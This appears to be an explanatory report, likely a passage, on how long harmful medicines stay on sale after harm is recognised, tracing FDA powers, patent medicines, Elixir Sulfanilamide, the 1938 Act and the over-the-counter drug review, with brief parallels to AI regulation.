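# The delay between recognised harm and product withdrawal: medicines and what they suggest about AI

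## How a harmful product is taken off sale and how the delay is measured

A medicine can pass its maker's tests and still injure some of the people who later take it. The maker or a public authority can then warn users, limit who can get the drug, or end its sale. In the United States that authority is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that licenses medicines and monitors them afterwards. Some harmful drugs leave the market within a year of the first report of injury, while others stay for well over a decade. Companies and governments now face similar choices about artificial intelligence (AI) systems that harm people who use them. In both fields, how long a product stays on sale after a harm is known depends heavily on what counts as knowing.

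### Four dates

The table defines four dates that can be fixed for most products, and gives each one for an invented drug launched in 1955.

| Date | Definition | Invented drug |
|---|---|---|
| First signal | The first published or officially received report linking the product to a harm | 1962: a doctor publishes a case report on two patients |
| Recognition | The first time a regulator, an official panel or the maker accepts that the product probably causes the harm | 1984: an FDA panel accepts the link |
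| First action | The first binding or requested step by an authority, such as a warning label, a restriction or a suspension | 1986: the FDA requires a warning |
| Withdrawal | The end of ordinary sale or service, whether an authority orders it or the maker chooses it | 1990: the maker stops selling the drug |

The signal-to-withdrawal delay for this drug is 28 years, and the recognition-to-withdrawal delay is six. Both figures are correct, but a critic of the company would quote the first and its lawyers the second. The delay from launch is 35 years, though nobody reported any harm in the first seven. The delay for real drugs also depends on the starting point. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) found a median of 18 years from launch to first withdrawal, but six years from the first reported reaction.

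Each starting point biases the measured delay. The 1962 paper was a case report, a description of harm in one or a few users, with no comparison group. Journals publish many case reports that turn out not to matter, and the ones that do can be identified only in hindsight, so a count from the first signal includes years in which a reasonable official might have done nothing. A count from recognition has the opposite bias, because the longer an authority puts off accepting the evidence, the shorter its delay appears. The two figures are therefore always given separately.

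The dates also do not always follow the order in the table. An authority may suspend a product as a precaution before anyone has accepted that it causes harm, and a maker may stop selling it without ever accepting that it does.

### Four stages

Between the first injury and the last sale, people have to detect the harm, prove its cause, decide what to do and carry out the decision.

Detection depends mostly on patients and doctors suspecting the drug and reporting it, and often nobody does. Onakpoya and colleagues list several reasons why doctors don't report, including lack of time, forgetfulness, conflicts of interest, not knowing how the reporting system works and doubt about whether the drug was to blame. The FDA supplements these voluntary reports by looking for patterns of injury in electronic health records, according to a comparison of drug and AI regulation by the AI Now Institute,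 a policy research organisation. Much of this stage comes before the first signal, so neither delay includes it.

Researchers at universities, in companies and at the FDA work to prove that a drug causes harm. This is difficult because many drug injuries look exactly like ordinary illness. In a hypothetical example, internal bleeding affects 10 in 100,000 people a year, and a drug raises this to 11. Among 10 million users there would be 1,100 cases a year. The drug would cause 100 of them, but examining any one patient may not reveal whether the drug was responsible. A case-control study compares past use of the drug in people who have the condition and in similar people who do not. But even a large study can miss a 10% increase, or fail to distinguish it from the effect of some other difference between the groups.

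Either the FDA or the maker can decide to withdraw a drug, and the maker can stop selling it at any time. By this stage the argument has moved from whether the drug does harm to whether the harm outweighs the benefit, and whether something milder than withdrawal would be enough. A company and an agency can disagree on these questions even when they accept all the same figures.

Manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacists carry out a withdrawal, and government lawyers, judges and marshals become involved if the company resists. A withdrawal can fail without the regulator noticing. *The FDA's Authority to Recall Products* (Burrows, 2010) cites a 2004 finding by congressional auditors that companies did not recover most recalled food, and that the FDA did not know how promptly or completely they were carrying out recalls.

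### The tools

The mildest tool is a warning label, which the FDA can require the maker of a human drug to add when new safety information appears. If a label is too weak, the FDA can require a safety programme that restricts how doctors and patients use the drug. The FDA's *FY 2025 Legislative Proposals*, a list of powers the agency wanted from Congress, describe both powers and ask for the same ones over animal drugs.

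To end a drug's sale altogether, the FDA usually starts by requesting a withdrawal. It tells the maker that a problem is serious enough to take the drug off sale, and asks the maker to stop selling it and give up the right to a hearing. If the maker agrees, the FDA withdraws the approval and publishes a short notice with both sides' views of the reasons. The federal regulations describe this procedure under the heading *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application* in the eCFR, the government's online edition.

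If the maker refuses to withdraw a drug, the FDA can order the withdrawal, but it must first offer a hearing. To act on safety grounds, it must find either that the drug is unsafe in its approved use or that new evidence, read together with the old, leaves the drug "not shown to be safe". Only the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who oversees the FDA, can suspend the approval without waiting for a hearing, and only after finding an imminent hazard to public health. The company then gets an expedited hearing.

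Withdrawing a drug's approval removes the permission to sell it, whereas a recall removes or corrects goods already on the market, though news reports often confuse the two. The eCFR's *General Provisions* define a recall as covering products that the FDA considers unlawful and would otherwise go to court over. The agency grades recalls by danger, from Class I, where serious injury or death is reasonably probable, to Class III, where harm is unlikely. Many recalls cover faulty batches of a drug that stays on sale. In November 2026, for example, Par Health recalled 46 lots of six injectable medicines because of stray particles, according to *Par Health Issues Voluntary Nationwide Recall of Certain Lots* (2026), published by the FDA. The regulations use the term "market withdrawal" for a removal that involves a minor violation or none at all, so it does not apply when a company pulls a deadly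 drug.

The FDA can request a recall of any drug, but for most drugs it cannot order one. Congress gave it that power in 2018 for controlled substances, which are drugs such as opioids whose trade is legally restricted because people abuse them. The FDA can also order recalls of biological products such as vaccines. In its 2025 proposals, it asked Congress to extend the power to all drugs, reporting that the great majority of companies agree to recalls when asked but that some refuse or delay extensively. The FDA's *Summary of FY 2026 Legislative Proposals* did not include this request. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting Americans from Unsafe Drugs Act of 2026*, a bill introduced in March 2026, would extend the power to all drugs.

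How much the missing power matters is debatable. Burrows records the FDA's earlier position that cooperation with industry was the quickest and most reliable way to get dangerous products off the market, and consumer groups' reply that some companies do not cooperate. Asking is probably quickest with willing firms, but an order would matter for unwilling ones, and a few of those could account for some very long delays.

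If a company refuses to withdraw a product, the government can ask a court for an injunction, which is a judge's order to stop breaking the law, or for a seizure of the goods. *Food Safety Issues*, a 2015 Congressional Research Service guide for members of Congress, describes both procedures for food, which comes under the same Act as drugs. In a seizure, the Justice Department files a complaint that names the goods as the defendant, the court issues a warrant, and a US marshal takes custody of the goods. If the owner contests the case, the government must show that its allegations are more likely true than not. To get a lasting injunction, it must show a violation and a real danger of another. In an emergency, a judge can act faster by granting a temporary restraining order, a short-term ban that can be issued without the company present.

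Under the FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2021), field staff, the centre responsible for the product, the enforcement division and the agency's lawyers normally confer on a proposed case before anyone submits the opening memo and evidence. The manual distinguishes the seizure of one bad batch from an "open-ended" seizure, which covers every unit of a product, whatever its batch. An inherently dangerous drug calls for an open-ended seizure.

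### Who has to prove what

The U.S. Code's *New drugs* (2016) forbids the sale of a new drug without an approved application, which must include full reports of the applicant's investigations into whether the drug is safe. Under this system, called premarket approval, the drug stays off the market until an authority has accepted the evidence. The delay harms the company and any patients the drug would have helped. Many over-the-counter medicines are instead sold under FDA rulebooks called OTC monographs, which allow whole classes of ingredients on sale without individual approval.

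Once a drug is on sale, the authority rather than the company has to make the case about its safety, and the drug continues to sell while the question is open. A company's request for one more study, which would have delayed its income before approval, now protects that income. The AI Now Institute accordingly judges the FDA's powers to be strongest before a drug enters the market and much weaker afterwards.

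The reversal is only partial. To withdraw approval, the FDA needs new evidence that undermines the original showing of safety, but it need not prove that the drug injures people, because "not shown to be safe" is sufficient grounds. The government has a heavier burden of proof in court, where it must prove a violation of the law.

Even an honestly run trial can miss rare harms before a drug goes on sale. If a drug causes one extra injury per 100,000 users a year, the expected number of extra injuries in a one-year trial of 5,000 people is 0.05, so the maker would have to run 20 such trials to expect a single case. Rare harms therefore tend to be found after launch, when the burden of proof has already shifted away from the maker. The FDA's 2026 proposals also describe fraudulent or unreliable data that in many instances came to light only after approval.

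The AI Now Institute found that, with few exceptions, AI systems reached commercial use in the United States without any standardised evaluation, leaving authorities to step in after harm had occurred.

### What a delay costs, and the opposite mistake

A simple formula turns a delay into a number of injured people:

**excess cases = users × excess risk per user per year × years of delay**

The excess risk is the yearly risk among users minus the risk the same people would run without the product. In an invented example, 10 million people take a drug with an excess risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, and the drug stays on sale for six years after the first signal. Over those six years it injures 10,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 6 = 600 people, although the risk is too small for any one user to notice.

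The formula assumes that use and risk stay constant, which they seldom do. If a warning label halves the number of users after three years, the total falls to 450, so an early first action can prevent many injuries even when withdrawal comes late. If the harm was recognised only two years before withdrawal, 200 of the 600 cases came after recognition, and those are the hardest to excuse. Users who lose one drug may also turn to another. If the substitute carries an excess risk of 0.4 in 100,000, six years on the original drug cause 360 more cases than an immediate switch would have.

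So far this section has assumed that the suspected drug is harmful, but an authority can also make the mistake of removing a safe one. If the drug is harmless and each year spares 2 in 100,000 of its users a serious illness, taking it away from 10 million people with nothing to replace it adds 200 cases a year, twice the yearly toll of the harmful drug above. Onakpoya and colleagues list the loss of effective treatments and of public confidence in medicines among the drawbacks of withdrawal.

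An authority that demands more proof will make fewer mistaken removals but leave more harmful products on sale for longer. Acting on early evidence has the opposite effect, and early evidence can be badly wrong. Burrows mentions a food-poisoning outbreak in which investigators first suspected raw tomatoes and eventually traced the illness to peppers. When Congress created recall orders for controlled substances, it included safeguards against this kind of error in the U.S. Code. The company can have a hearing within 10 days, and the law bars a recall order if recalling the drug would endanger health more than leaving it in use.

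A reversible first step eases some of the conflict. Onakpoya and colleagues suggest that regulators consider temporarily suspending or restricting a drug while formal studies go ahead. A suspension still deprives patients of a drug that may be safe, but perhaps only for months, whereas a mistaken withdrawal could be permanent.

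## Patent medicines in the United States, 1905 to 1938

Patent medicines were branded remedies that companies sold directly to the public, usually without disclosing what they contained. Despite the name, few had patents. The US Patent Office registered their trade marks without asking what the medicines contained. In *The Great American Fraud*, a series for *Collier's Weekly*, the journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams (1905) estimated that Americans would spend about $75 million on patent medicines that year.

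Adams divided the remedies that people swallowed into harmless frauds and dangerous drugs. The dangerous ones included cough and soothing syrups with opium or morphine, catarrh powders (for blocked noses) with cocaine, and headache powders with acetanilid, a painkiller that depresses the heart. Harmless frauds could also lead to deaths. Many companies advertised cures for consumption (tuberculosis), which no medicine of the time could cure. A patient who trusted one might neglect the fresh air and careful diet that gave some chance of recovery. Adams observed that the seller was safe from blame because the patient would probably have died anyway.

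The evidence against acetanilid was more direct. Adams collected newspaper reports of 23 people who died between October 1903 and August 1905 after taking headache remedies that contained it. These were only case reports, and some of the dead had reportedly taken too much. The doses are stronger evidence. A full dose of Bromo-Seltzer, a popular headache remedy, contained about ten grains of acetanilid. The official American drug handbook gave the dose as four grains, and as little as five had killed people.

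Newspaper readers could hardly have noticed the pattern, because local papers nearly always left out the name of the remedy. Newspapers got part of their income from the makers' advertising. F. J. Cheney, who made a catarrh cure, put a clause in red type into his advertising contracts that cancelled them if a hostile law passed. He boasted to other makers that when an Illinois legislator threatened him with a bill, he reminded about forty papers of the clause, and within a week every one had printed an article on his side. Many large firms copied the clause. When North Dakota passed a law requiring labels to disclose certain drugs, the makers' trade association resolved that its members would sell nothing there.

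More than two years before Adams wrote, chemists at New York City's Health Department had found dangerous amounts of cocaine in several catarrh powders, but the department had not published the results. The harm was arguably recognised in about 1903, but that did not help anyone using the powders. In Chicago, a druggist noticed shop girls buying a catarrh powder in growing numbers and had the Board of Health analyse it. He stopped selling it and started a campaign that led to a city ban. The maker then brought out a version without cocaine, but hardly anyone bought it.

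The American Medical Association (AMA), the main professional body for doctors, had begun its own exposures by 1905. Its new Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry examined remedies that companies advertised to doctors and published some blunt reports. But doctors were late to act, and Adams found that nearly all medical journals carried the same kind of advertising.

### What the 1906 Act required

The Food and Drugs Act, which became law on 30 June 1906, made it a crime to ship misbranded drugs from one state to another. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Johnson* (1911) reproduces the Act's definition of misbranding, which covered drugs that imitated another product or whose labels made false or misleading statements about the drug or its ingredients. Labels also had to state the quantity of any alcohol, morphine, opium, cocaine, heroin, chloroform, cannabis, acetanilid and a few other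 substances.

The Bureau of Chemistry, a part of the Department of Agriculture that later became the FDA, tested products for violations. According to *Commemorating the 80th anniversary* (Junod, 2018), a speech on the history of the drug laws, the bureau's head, Harvey Wiley, believed that offenders would comply once chemists explained their violations to them.

The Act did not ban harmful drugs, as the law professor David Cavers pointed out in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. The government could not stop the sale of even a lethal drug if it met its own stated strength and had an honest label. Nobody had to test a medicine before selling it. The rules on false statements covered labels but not advertisements, so a company could move a claim from the label to a newspaper advertisement. The list of substances that labels had to declare also had gaps. Shiloh's Consumption Cure,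 one of the products Adams attacked, contained chloroform and prussic acid. The maker now had to declare the chloroform but not the prussic acid, one of the deadliest poisons known.

Listing ingredients on labels could also help people find harmful drugs. A New York druggist told Adams that some customers read the labels of catarrh powders to pick the one with the most cocaine. Adams thought a skull and crossbones on headache powders would prevent many deaths, because buyers did not know the powders were dangerous. But he considered any label inadequate for medicines containing opium or cocaine, and wanted them sold under the same restrictions as the pure drugs.

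### Mrs. Winslow's Soothing Syrup

Mrs. Winslow's Soothing Syrup, a mixture of morphine and alcohol for teething babies, was sold from Bangor, Maine, by 1849. Its makers advertised it as perfectly harmless. In 1860 the *American Medical Times* warned that parents who used the syrup were often "relieved of all further care of their infants" (quoted in Queensland Museum's *Behind the Scenes*, 2011). An earlier warning may exist, but this report uses 1860 as the date of the first signal.

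Sales of the syrup grew regardless. One of the owners reported in an 1868 court case that he was selling more than 1.5 million bottles a year, according to *Mrs. Winslow's Soothing Syrup*, a note from the Wood Library-Museum, a museum of anaesthesia. In 1872 a Dr McNutt described a poisoned infant in the *American Journal of Pharmacy*, in an article that called for a ban on opium in children's remedies and is quoted in Morris's historical essay *Opium*. Hirsh's *Notes on a Case of Poisoning from Mrs. Winslow's Soothing Syrup* describes another poisoning, which a doctor reported to colleagues in Philadelphia in September 1884.

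Nobody knows how many children the syrup killed. Climo, writing for the International Museum of Surgical Science, explains that no statistics exist because people seldom suspected it as the cause of a death. Some accounts put the number in the thousands, but this is a guess. Addiction was easier to see. A druggist in San José, California, told *Collier's* that a mother was buying a bottle every third day for a baby about a year old, even after he sent her a warning.

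The first American action with a known date was in 1905, when New York State's Board of Pharmacy required a poison label on every bottle. Adams noted that England had long required one. The 1906 Act then made the company state how much morphine the syrup contained. In 1911 the AMA attacked the syrup again in a chapter headed "Baby Killers", which described four more deaths.

According to Bause's *Mrs. Winslow's Soothing Syrup*, the syrup originally contained 65 milligrams of morphine per fluid ounce, which fell to 26 in 1911 and to zero in 1915. Bause attributes the reductions to legislation followed by litigation. The National Library of Medicine mainly credits the Harrison Act of 1914, a federal narcotics law that followed campaigns by the AMA and the press and a pledge by retail druggists to stop selling such syrups over the counter. The dates fit that account, because the morphine remained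 through eight years of compulsory disclosure and was removed soon after Congress restricted narcotics themselves.

The makers also had to drop the word "soothing" from the name, but they kept selling the syrup until about 1930. The date of withdrawal therefore depends on whether the product is defined as an opiate for babies or as the brand. Ordinary sale of the opiate ended in 1915, which gives a signal-to-withdrawal delay of 55 years and a recognition-to-withdrawal delay of ten, counting from the New York label. Using the brand's end date adds about 15 years to each delay, but the syrup contained no morphine during those years, so 1915 is the better date for measuring harm.

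### False cures and the intent to deceive

The other main abuse was the false promise of a cure. From 1906 officials treated such promises on labels as misbranding, until *United States v. Johnson* stopped them. The defendant had shipped a set of remedies called "Dr. Johnson's Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer" from Missouri to Washington, D.C. The labels implied that the remedies cured cancer and carried the words "Guaranteed under the Pure Food and Drugs Act". Prosecutors alleged that he knew the claims were false. A district judge dismissed the charges, and the government appealed to the Supreme Court.

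The government argued that the fake cure-all was the worst misbranding in the trade, and that Congress had rejected a substitute bill because it did not cover such claims. Johnson's lawyers replied that a promised cure was a forecast rather than a statement of fact. They added that doctors of different schools disagreed about whether drugs worked at all, and that judges should read a criminal law narrowly.

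Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the majority on 29 May 1911, held that the Act covered only false statements about a drug's identity, possibly including its strength, quality and purity. He relied mostly on the Act's wording. Its examples of misbranding, such as imitation and undeclared morphine, all concerned what was in the package. The Act also punished sellers for honest mistakes. Holmes thought it natural to make sellers bear that risk for the contents of the bottle, but unlikely that Congress meant to punish "mistaken praise". Congress had also left the question of misbranding to the Bureau of Chemistry, whose staff could analyse ingredients but had no special knowledge of medical effects.

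Three justices dissented. The majority's reading of the text is defensible, but it had strange consequences. Under that reading, it was a crime to misstate the morphine content of a cough syrup but not to claim, knowing it was false, that a medicine cured cancer.

Congress responded within 15 months with the Sherley Amendment of 23 August 1912, which extended misbranding to "false and fraudulent" claims about a drug's effects. The makers of a remedy called Eckman's Alterative challenged the amendment, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in *Seven Cases v. United States* (1916). The word "fraudulent" meant that the government had to prove an intent to deceive as well as a false claim. Cavers wrote that this in effect gave a licence to the ignorant seller who believed in a useless drug.

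B&M began as a horse liniment and was later sold as a cure for tuberculosis and many other ailments. The government took ten years and spent $75,000 to get the tuberculosis claims off its label. Banbar, an extract of the horsetail plant, was sold as a treatment for diabetes. It was not poisonous, but a diabetic who took it instead of insulin would die. The government prosecuted its producer under the Sherley Amendment, but the jury acquitted him.

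### Five years in Congress

In spring 1933 Rexford Tugwell, the Assistant Secretary of Agriculture, got President Franklin Roosevelt's approval for a new law. FDA officials and the department's lawyers drafted it with a few outside advisers, including Cavers. Senator Royal Copeland, a doctor who had once run New York City's Health Department, introduced the bill on 12 June 1933.

The bill addressed the main gaps in the 1906 Act. It would outlaw any drug that was or might be dangerous to health when used as the label directed. Claims of cure would have to match the general agreement of medical opinion, regardless of the seller's state of mind. Makers would have to print their formulas on the label, and the FDA would police advertising as well as labels. The bill did not require drugs to be tested or licensed before sale. The drafters had instructions to keep the existing system, in which the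 FDA looked for violations after drugs went on sale, and Cavers believed that Congress would not have accepted anything more ambitious.

Officials could not lawfully spend public money on lobbying Congress, so they assembled an exhibition of products they had little or no power to stop. A columnist named it the "Chamber of Horrors", and Banbar was prominent in it. The press mostly ignored the bill, which threatened its advertising income. By Cavers's count, the *New York Times* gave the bill only one front-page story in five years, about a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

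The makers of patent medicines concentrated on limiting seizures. The FDA's strongest tool against a dangerous or fraudulent product was to seize it in many places at once, which forced the owner to defend cases all over the country. In 1935 the Senate voted 44 to 29, over Copeland's opposition, to allow only one seizure of a misbranded drug at a time unless the drug was imminently dangerous. Cavers pointed out that under such a rule a fake influenza remedy could stay on sale until the epidemic was over.

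Other disputes had little to do with drugs. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which already regulated advertising in general, lobbied hard to keep the FDA out of it, and in June 1936 the House defeated that year's bill over this question by 190 votes to 70. Apple growers, who sprayed their fruit with lead arsenate, wanted judges to be able to overrule the government's limits on poisonous residues. The Senate passed a version of the bill in May 1935 and another in March 1937, but by autumn 1937 the House had still not acted on the second.

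### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide was a new and effective drug for streptococcal infections, and doctors had used it safely as tablets and powder. The FDA already had some concerns about it. *Sulfanilamide and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, an account from the pharmacy history institute AIHP, reports that the agency surveyed manufacturers in summer 1937 and drafted an outline for regulating the drug, but did not put it into effect in time.

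*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts what followed. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South wanted sulfanilamide as a liquid. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that it would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze. The laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for safety. A few animal tests would have shown that it was deadly, and several medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys. The law did not require the company to test the mixture or check the literature. The company sent out the first of 633 shipments in early September.

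On 11 October doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported to the AMA that an unfamiliar sulfanilamide preparation had killed several patients. The AMA's laboratory identified the solvent as the poison, and the association issued warnings in newspapers and on the radio. The FDA heard of the deaths on 14 October from a doctor in New York. One of its inspectors soon confirmed that eight children and one adult had died after taking the elixir.

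When inspectors reached Massengill, the company had already sent telegrams to more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors, asking for the product back without mentioning that it could kill. The FDA insisted on a second round, which warned that the elixir might be dangerous to life and told recipients to return all stocks at the company's expense.

Rather than rely on the telegrams, the FDA assigned almost all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to the search, and state and local health officials joined in. They went through shipping records and order slips, including 20,000 sales slips at one business, and tracked down the company's 200 salesmen. One in Texas gave up his information only after state authorities jailed him. Some druggists had sold the elixir to strangers without a prescription, and some doctors had not recorded the patient's address. Other doctors hid deaths. One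 in South Carolina told an inspector that none of his five patients on the elixir had died, when four had. The inspector asked around the town and eventually found a bottle on the grave of a mill worker, where the family had left it according to custom.

The search recovered 234 gallons and one pint of the 240 gallons that the company had distributed. Patients had taken most of the rest. Cavers, writing soon afterwards, put the deaths at at least 73 and perhaps more than 90. The usual figure now is 105, which The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* breaks down into 71 adults and 34 children. The same article credits the search with saving as many as 4,000 lives. The 47 unrecovered pints killed 105 people, so at the same rate the 1,873 recovered pints would have killed about 4,200. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that patients would have kept taking the elixir after the public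 warnings.

Selling an untested poison as a medicine was not an offence, but "elixir" meant a solution in alcohol and Massengill's product contained none, so the government made 25 seizures for misbranding. If the company had called the product a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal power to ensure its recovery. Massengill paid a fine of about $26,000, according to EBSCO's *Prescription Elixir Causes More than One Hundred Deaths*. By October 1938 victims' relatives had collected more than $150,000 in civil suits, according to TIME's *Medicine* (1938). Massengill's owner denied any responsibility, and Watkins killed himself.

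| | Mrs. Winslow's Soothing Syrup | Elixir Sulfanilamide |
|---|---|---|
| First signal | 1860 | 11 October 1937 |
| Recognition | 1905 | Mid-October 1937 |
| First action | 1905: poison label in New York | Mid-October 1937: FDA demands stronger telegrams |
| Withdrawal | 1915: morphine removed | Autumn 1937 |
| Signal-to-withdrawal delay | 55 years | Weeks |
| Recognition-to-withdrawal delay | 10 years | Weeks |

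The syrup and the elixir both poisoned children, and the law was hardly stronger in 1937 than in 1915, but the elixir was much easier to deal with for other reasons. Its victims died of kidney failure within about three weeks, in clusters, after taking the same new product, so doctors could identify the cause in days. It came from one company, which had shipping records and no established trade in the product to defend. The syrup had decades of loyal customers, and its victims were babies, whose deaths people put down to other causes.

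Even so, the elixir had been on sale for about five weeks before the first report. Only a check before sale, not a quicker search, would have saved the patients who died in that time.

### What the 1938 Act changed

Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, five years after Copeland introduced the first bill. The maker of a new drug now had to send the Secretary of Agriculture an application with full reports of the drug's safety tests, ingredients, manufacturing methods and proposed label. The Secretary could refuse the application if the tests were inadequate, or if there was too little information to tell whether the drug was safe. This moved the burden of proof before sale to the company. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Wax, 1995) describes the change as the end of the FDA's role as mainly a policing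 agency.

This was a weaker form of premarket approval than today's. An application took effect automatically after 60 days, allowing the drug to be sold, unless the Secretary refused it or postponed the decision, which he could do for up to 180 days from filing. None of the grounds for refusal concerned whether the drug worked. Once a drug was on sale, the Secretary could suspend it for safety reasons only if new evidence showed it to be unsafe. Because the procedure applied only to new drugs, older medicines stayed on the market unless the government could prove a violation.

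For those older medicines, other parts of the Act mattered more. The government could now act against any drug that was dangerous when used as its label directed, and could challenge false claims without proving intent to deceive. Labels had to carry adequate directions and warnings, and those of listed narcotics and sedatives had to state that the drug might be habit-forming. The government could also seek injunctions. But the FTC kept control of advertising, which Cavers considered the reformers' main defeat.

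### Did the deaths cause the reform?

Carpenter and Sin write in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) that scholars commonly say new regulation follows crises, tragedies or scandals. The 1938 Act is a standard example. In an older history of the agency, the FDA credits the outcry over the elixir with pushing the bill through Congress, and adds that other health laws also passed only after a disaster.

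Most of the Act was drafted before the elixir existed. The ban on dangerous drugs, the measures against false claims and the compulsory warnings all come from the 1933 bill or its early revisions. Cavers wrote that there was seldom reason to doubt that some new law would pass, and that the fight was over its strength. The Senate had passed a bill twice before the disaster, and by 1937 the obstacle was the House. This counts against Wax's view, as *The Scientist* reports it, that it took a disaster to move the Senate.

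Congress clearly added the check on new drugs because of the deaths. Copeland introduced a bill for it in the short special session that autumn, the Senate passed it without debate in May 1938, and Congress put a similar House version into the final Act. The drafters had not produced this clause in five years of work, and they had thought licensing politically impossible. Cavers conceded that the elixir might well have reached patients even if Congress had passed the 1933 bill on time. The FDA would have had a proper reason to seize it, but only after people began to die.

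The deaths probably speeded up the rest of the Act too, though it is impossible to say by how much. Opposition continued. In March 1938, five months after the poisonings, Congress gave the FTC the power over drug advertising that the reformers had wanted for the FDA. On 1 June the House was still siding with the apple growers, and only a last-minute compromise softened the clause the growers wanted.

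Deaths and injuries from other medicines had not pushed Congress to pass a new law. After the elixir poisonings, the FDA's chief, Walter Campbell, reminded the public that dinitrophenol had been killing and blinding people since it came on the market some years earlier, and was still doing so. He also listed deaths from cinchophen, a painkiller that damaged the liver, and poisonings from radium preparations. The elixir, by contrast, killed about a hundred people in two months, many of them children, and one company was plainly to blame.

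Britain's experience helps test explanations that rely on American courts and lobbies. A House of Commons committee investigated patent medicines over three parliamentary sessions, and its *Report from the Select Committee on Patent Medicines* (1914) went to the printers on 4 August 1914, the day Britain entered the First World War. According to The Spectator's *Secret Remedies* (1914), the committee proposed a government department that would keep a confidential register of every remedy's ingredients and have the power to take legal action against harmful remedies. The magazine judged further steps impossible at the time. It also noted that almost all newspapers drew much of their income from patent medicine advertising, which made public criticism difficult, as it had in America. The committee had hoped that the new National Insurance scheme would shrink the trade, but a 1938 book review,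 *A Pill For The Public*, found that it had not. Parliament passed the Pharmacy and Medicines Act in 1941, 27 years after the report, and the First World War can account for only the first four of those years.

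## The FDA's review of over-the-counter drugs, 1972 to 2026

The 1938 Act required companies to show that new drugs were safe, but not that they worked. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in Europe and elsewhere. The amendments required companies to provide substantial evidence that a new drug had the effect claimed on its label. This requirement applied to both over-the-counter (OTC) and prescription drugs, and it raised the question of what to do about medicines already on sale.

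The FDA began with drugs it had cleared since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. From 1966, expert panels at the National Academy of Sciences reviewed them one at a time. Hundreds of drugs came off the market as a result, according to *A Decongestant Debate That Won’t Clear Up* (2026), an article in the online science magazine Undark.

This method was far too slow for OTC drugs. Guo, Kingham and Spangler report in *An Unofficial Legislative History of Over-the-Counter Monograph Reform* that the panels had covered only 420 of them by 1972, when the FDA estimated that 100,000 to 500,000 were on the market. Most had never gone through an FDA application, and some were old enough to be exempt from the new requirements. The government would have had to argue over those exemptions in court, product by product. A company that lost would have had to change its product while a competitor with an exemption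 went on selling something very similar.

Nearly all of these products, however, were made from the same active ingredients, about 200 by the FDA's estimate. Evidence on one antacid ingredient was relevant to every product that contained it. In January 1972 the agency therefore proposed to review OTC ingredients by class, such as antacids or cold remedies, and to write an OTC monograph (a rulebook that replaces individual approval) for each class. The job was still bigger than the FDA expected, because there were about 700 ingredients to review.

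### From expert panel to final rule

The FDA adopted the procedure on 11 May 1972. For each class of drugs, it appointed a panel of outside experts, who studied the evidence and sorted the ingredients into three categories:

| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| I | Generally recognised as safe and effective for the labelled use |
| II | Not generally recognised as safe and effective, or misleadingly labelled |
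| III | Too little evidence to decide |

To count as effective, an ingredient had to be reasonably expected to give clinically significant relief to a significant proportion of users. Controlled clinical trials were the best evidence. The panels could also consider unpublished studies and experience from years of sales, but sales experience alone was not enough.

The FDA then published the panel's report as a proposed monograph and invited comments. After reading them, it issued its own conclusions in a tentative final monograph, took more comments and sometimes held a hearing. The last step was a final monograph, which had the force of law. Once it took effect, a company using an ingredient the monograph left out had to reformulate the product, stop selling it or apply for its approval as a new drug.

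Seventeen panels held 508 meetings and delivered their last report in 1983. In this first review, they accepted 30% of the ingredients in American OTC medicines (Category I) and did not accept the rest, putting 34% in Category II and 36% in Category III.

### Why unproven drugs stayed on sale

From 1972 the FDA suspended enforcement against over-the-counter drugs under review, except in cases of fraud or serious danger to health. It could not have pursued so many products at once, and taking every unproven drug off the market would also have removed some that worked.

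New products could enter the market on a favourable opinion years before the final rule, whereas existing products usually stayed on sale until that rule, even after an unfavourable opinion. The FDA had asked the panels to consider whether any prescription drugs were suitable for sale without a prescription. The panels recommended only about 15 of the roughly 1,000 ingredients then under study, but manufacturers began selling these over the counter on the basis of panel reports, and sometimes of informal discussions at panel meetings. In 1976 the FDA adopted a rule allowing early sale, at the company's own risk, once an ingredient had Category I status in a proposed or tentative monograph.

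The regulations were even more lenient towards Category III ingredients, which companies could keep selling after the final monograph while they gathered more evidence. Consumers challenged this in *Cutler v. Kennedy*, and on 16 July 1979 a federal court ruled that the FDA had no authority to formally permit such sales.

The FDA withdrew the permission and moved extra research earlier in the process. A September 1981 rule gave companies 12 months after the tentative monograph to submit new evidence. If an ingredient was still unproven when the final monograph took effect, its makers could no longer sell it under the monograph system.

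The ruling in *Cutler v. Kennedy* had less effect on what pharmacies sold than this suggests. The FDA believed the court had not addressed products still under review, and in an October 1980 enforcement guide it advised its staff to leave them alone unless they might endanger health. According to Guo and colleagues, manufacturers relied on this guide and a companion to it for the next forty years. Under the ruling, unproven ingredients had to be removed only once the FDA issued a final rule, so their makers gained from every year the rule was delayed.

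Consumers sued again over the enforcement policy and the slow progress of the review. In *Cutler v. Hayes* (1987), a federal appeals court accepted that an agency with limited resources could give ineffective drugs a lower priority than dangerous ones. The judges also thought it would be pointless, and financially disastrous for manufacturers, to remove a drug that later evidence might show to be effective. But they found that the review had "progressed sluggishly at best", and told the lower court to reconsider whether the delay was unreasonable. The FDA had predicted that it might finish by 1990, and the consumers' evidence suggested it would take until nearly 2000, but the review was still incomplete in 2020.

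### Acetaminophen and triclosan

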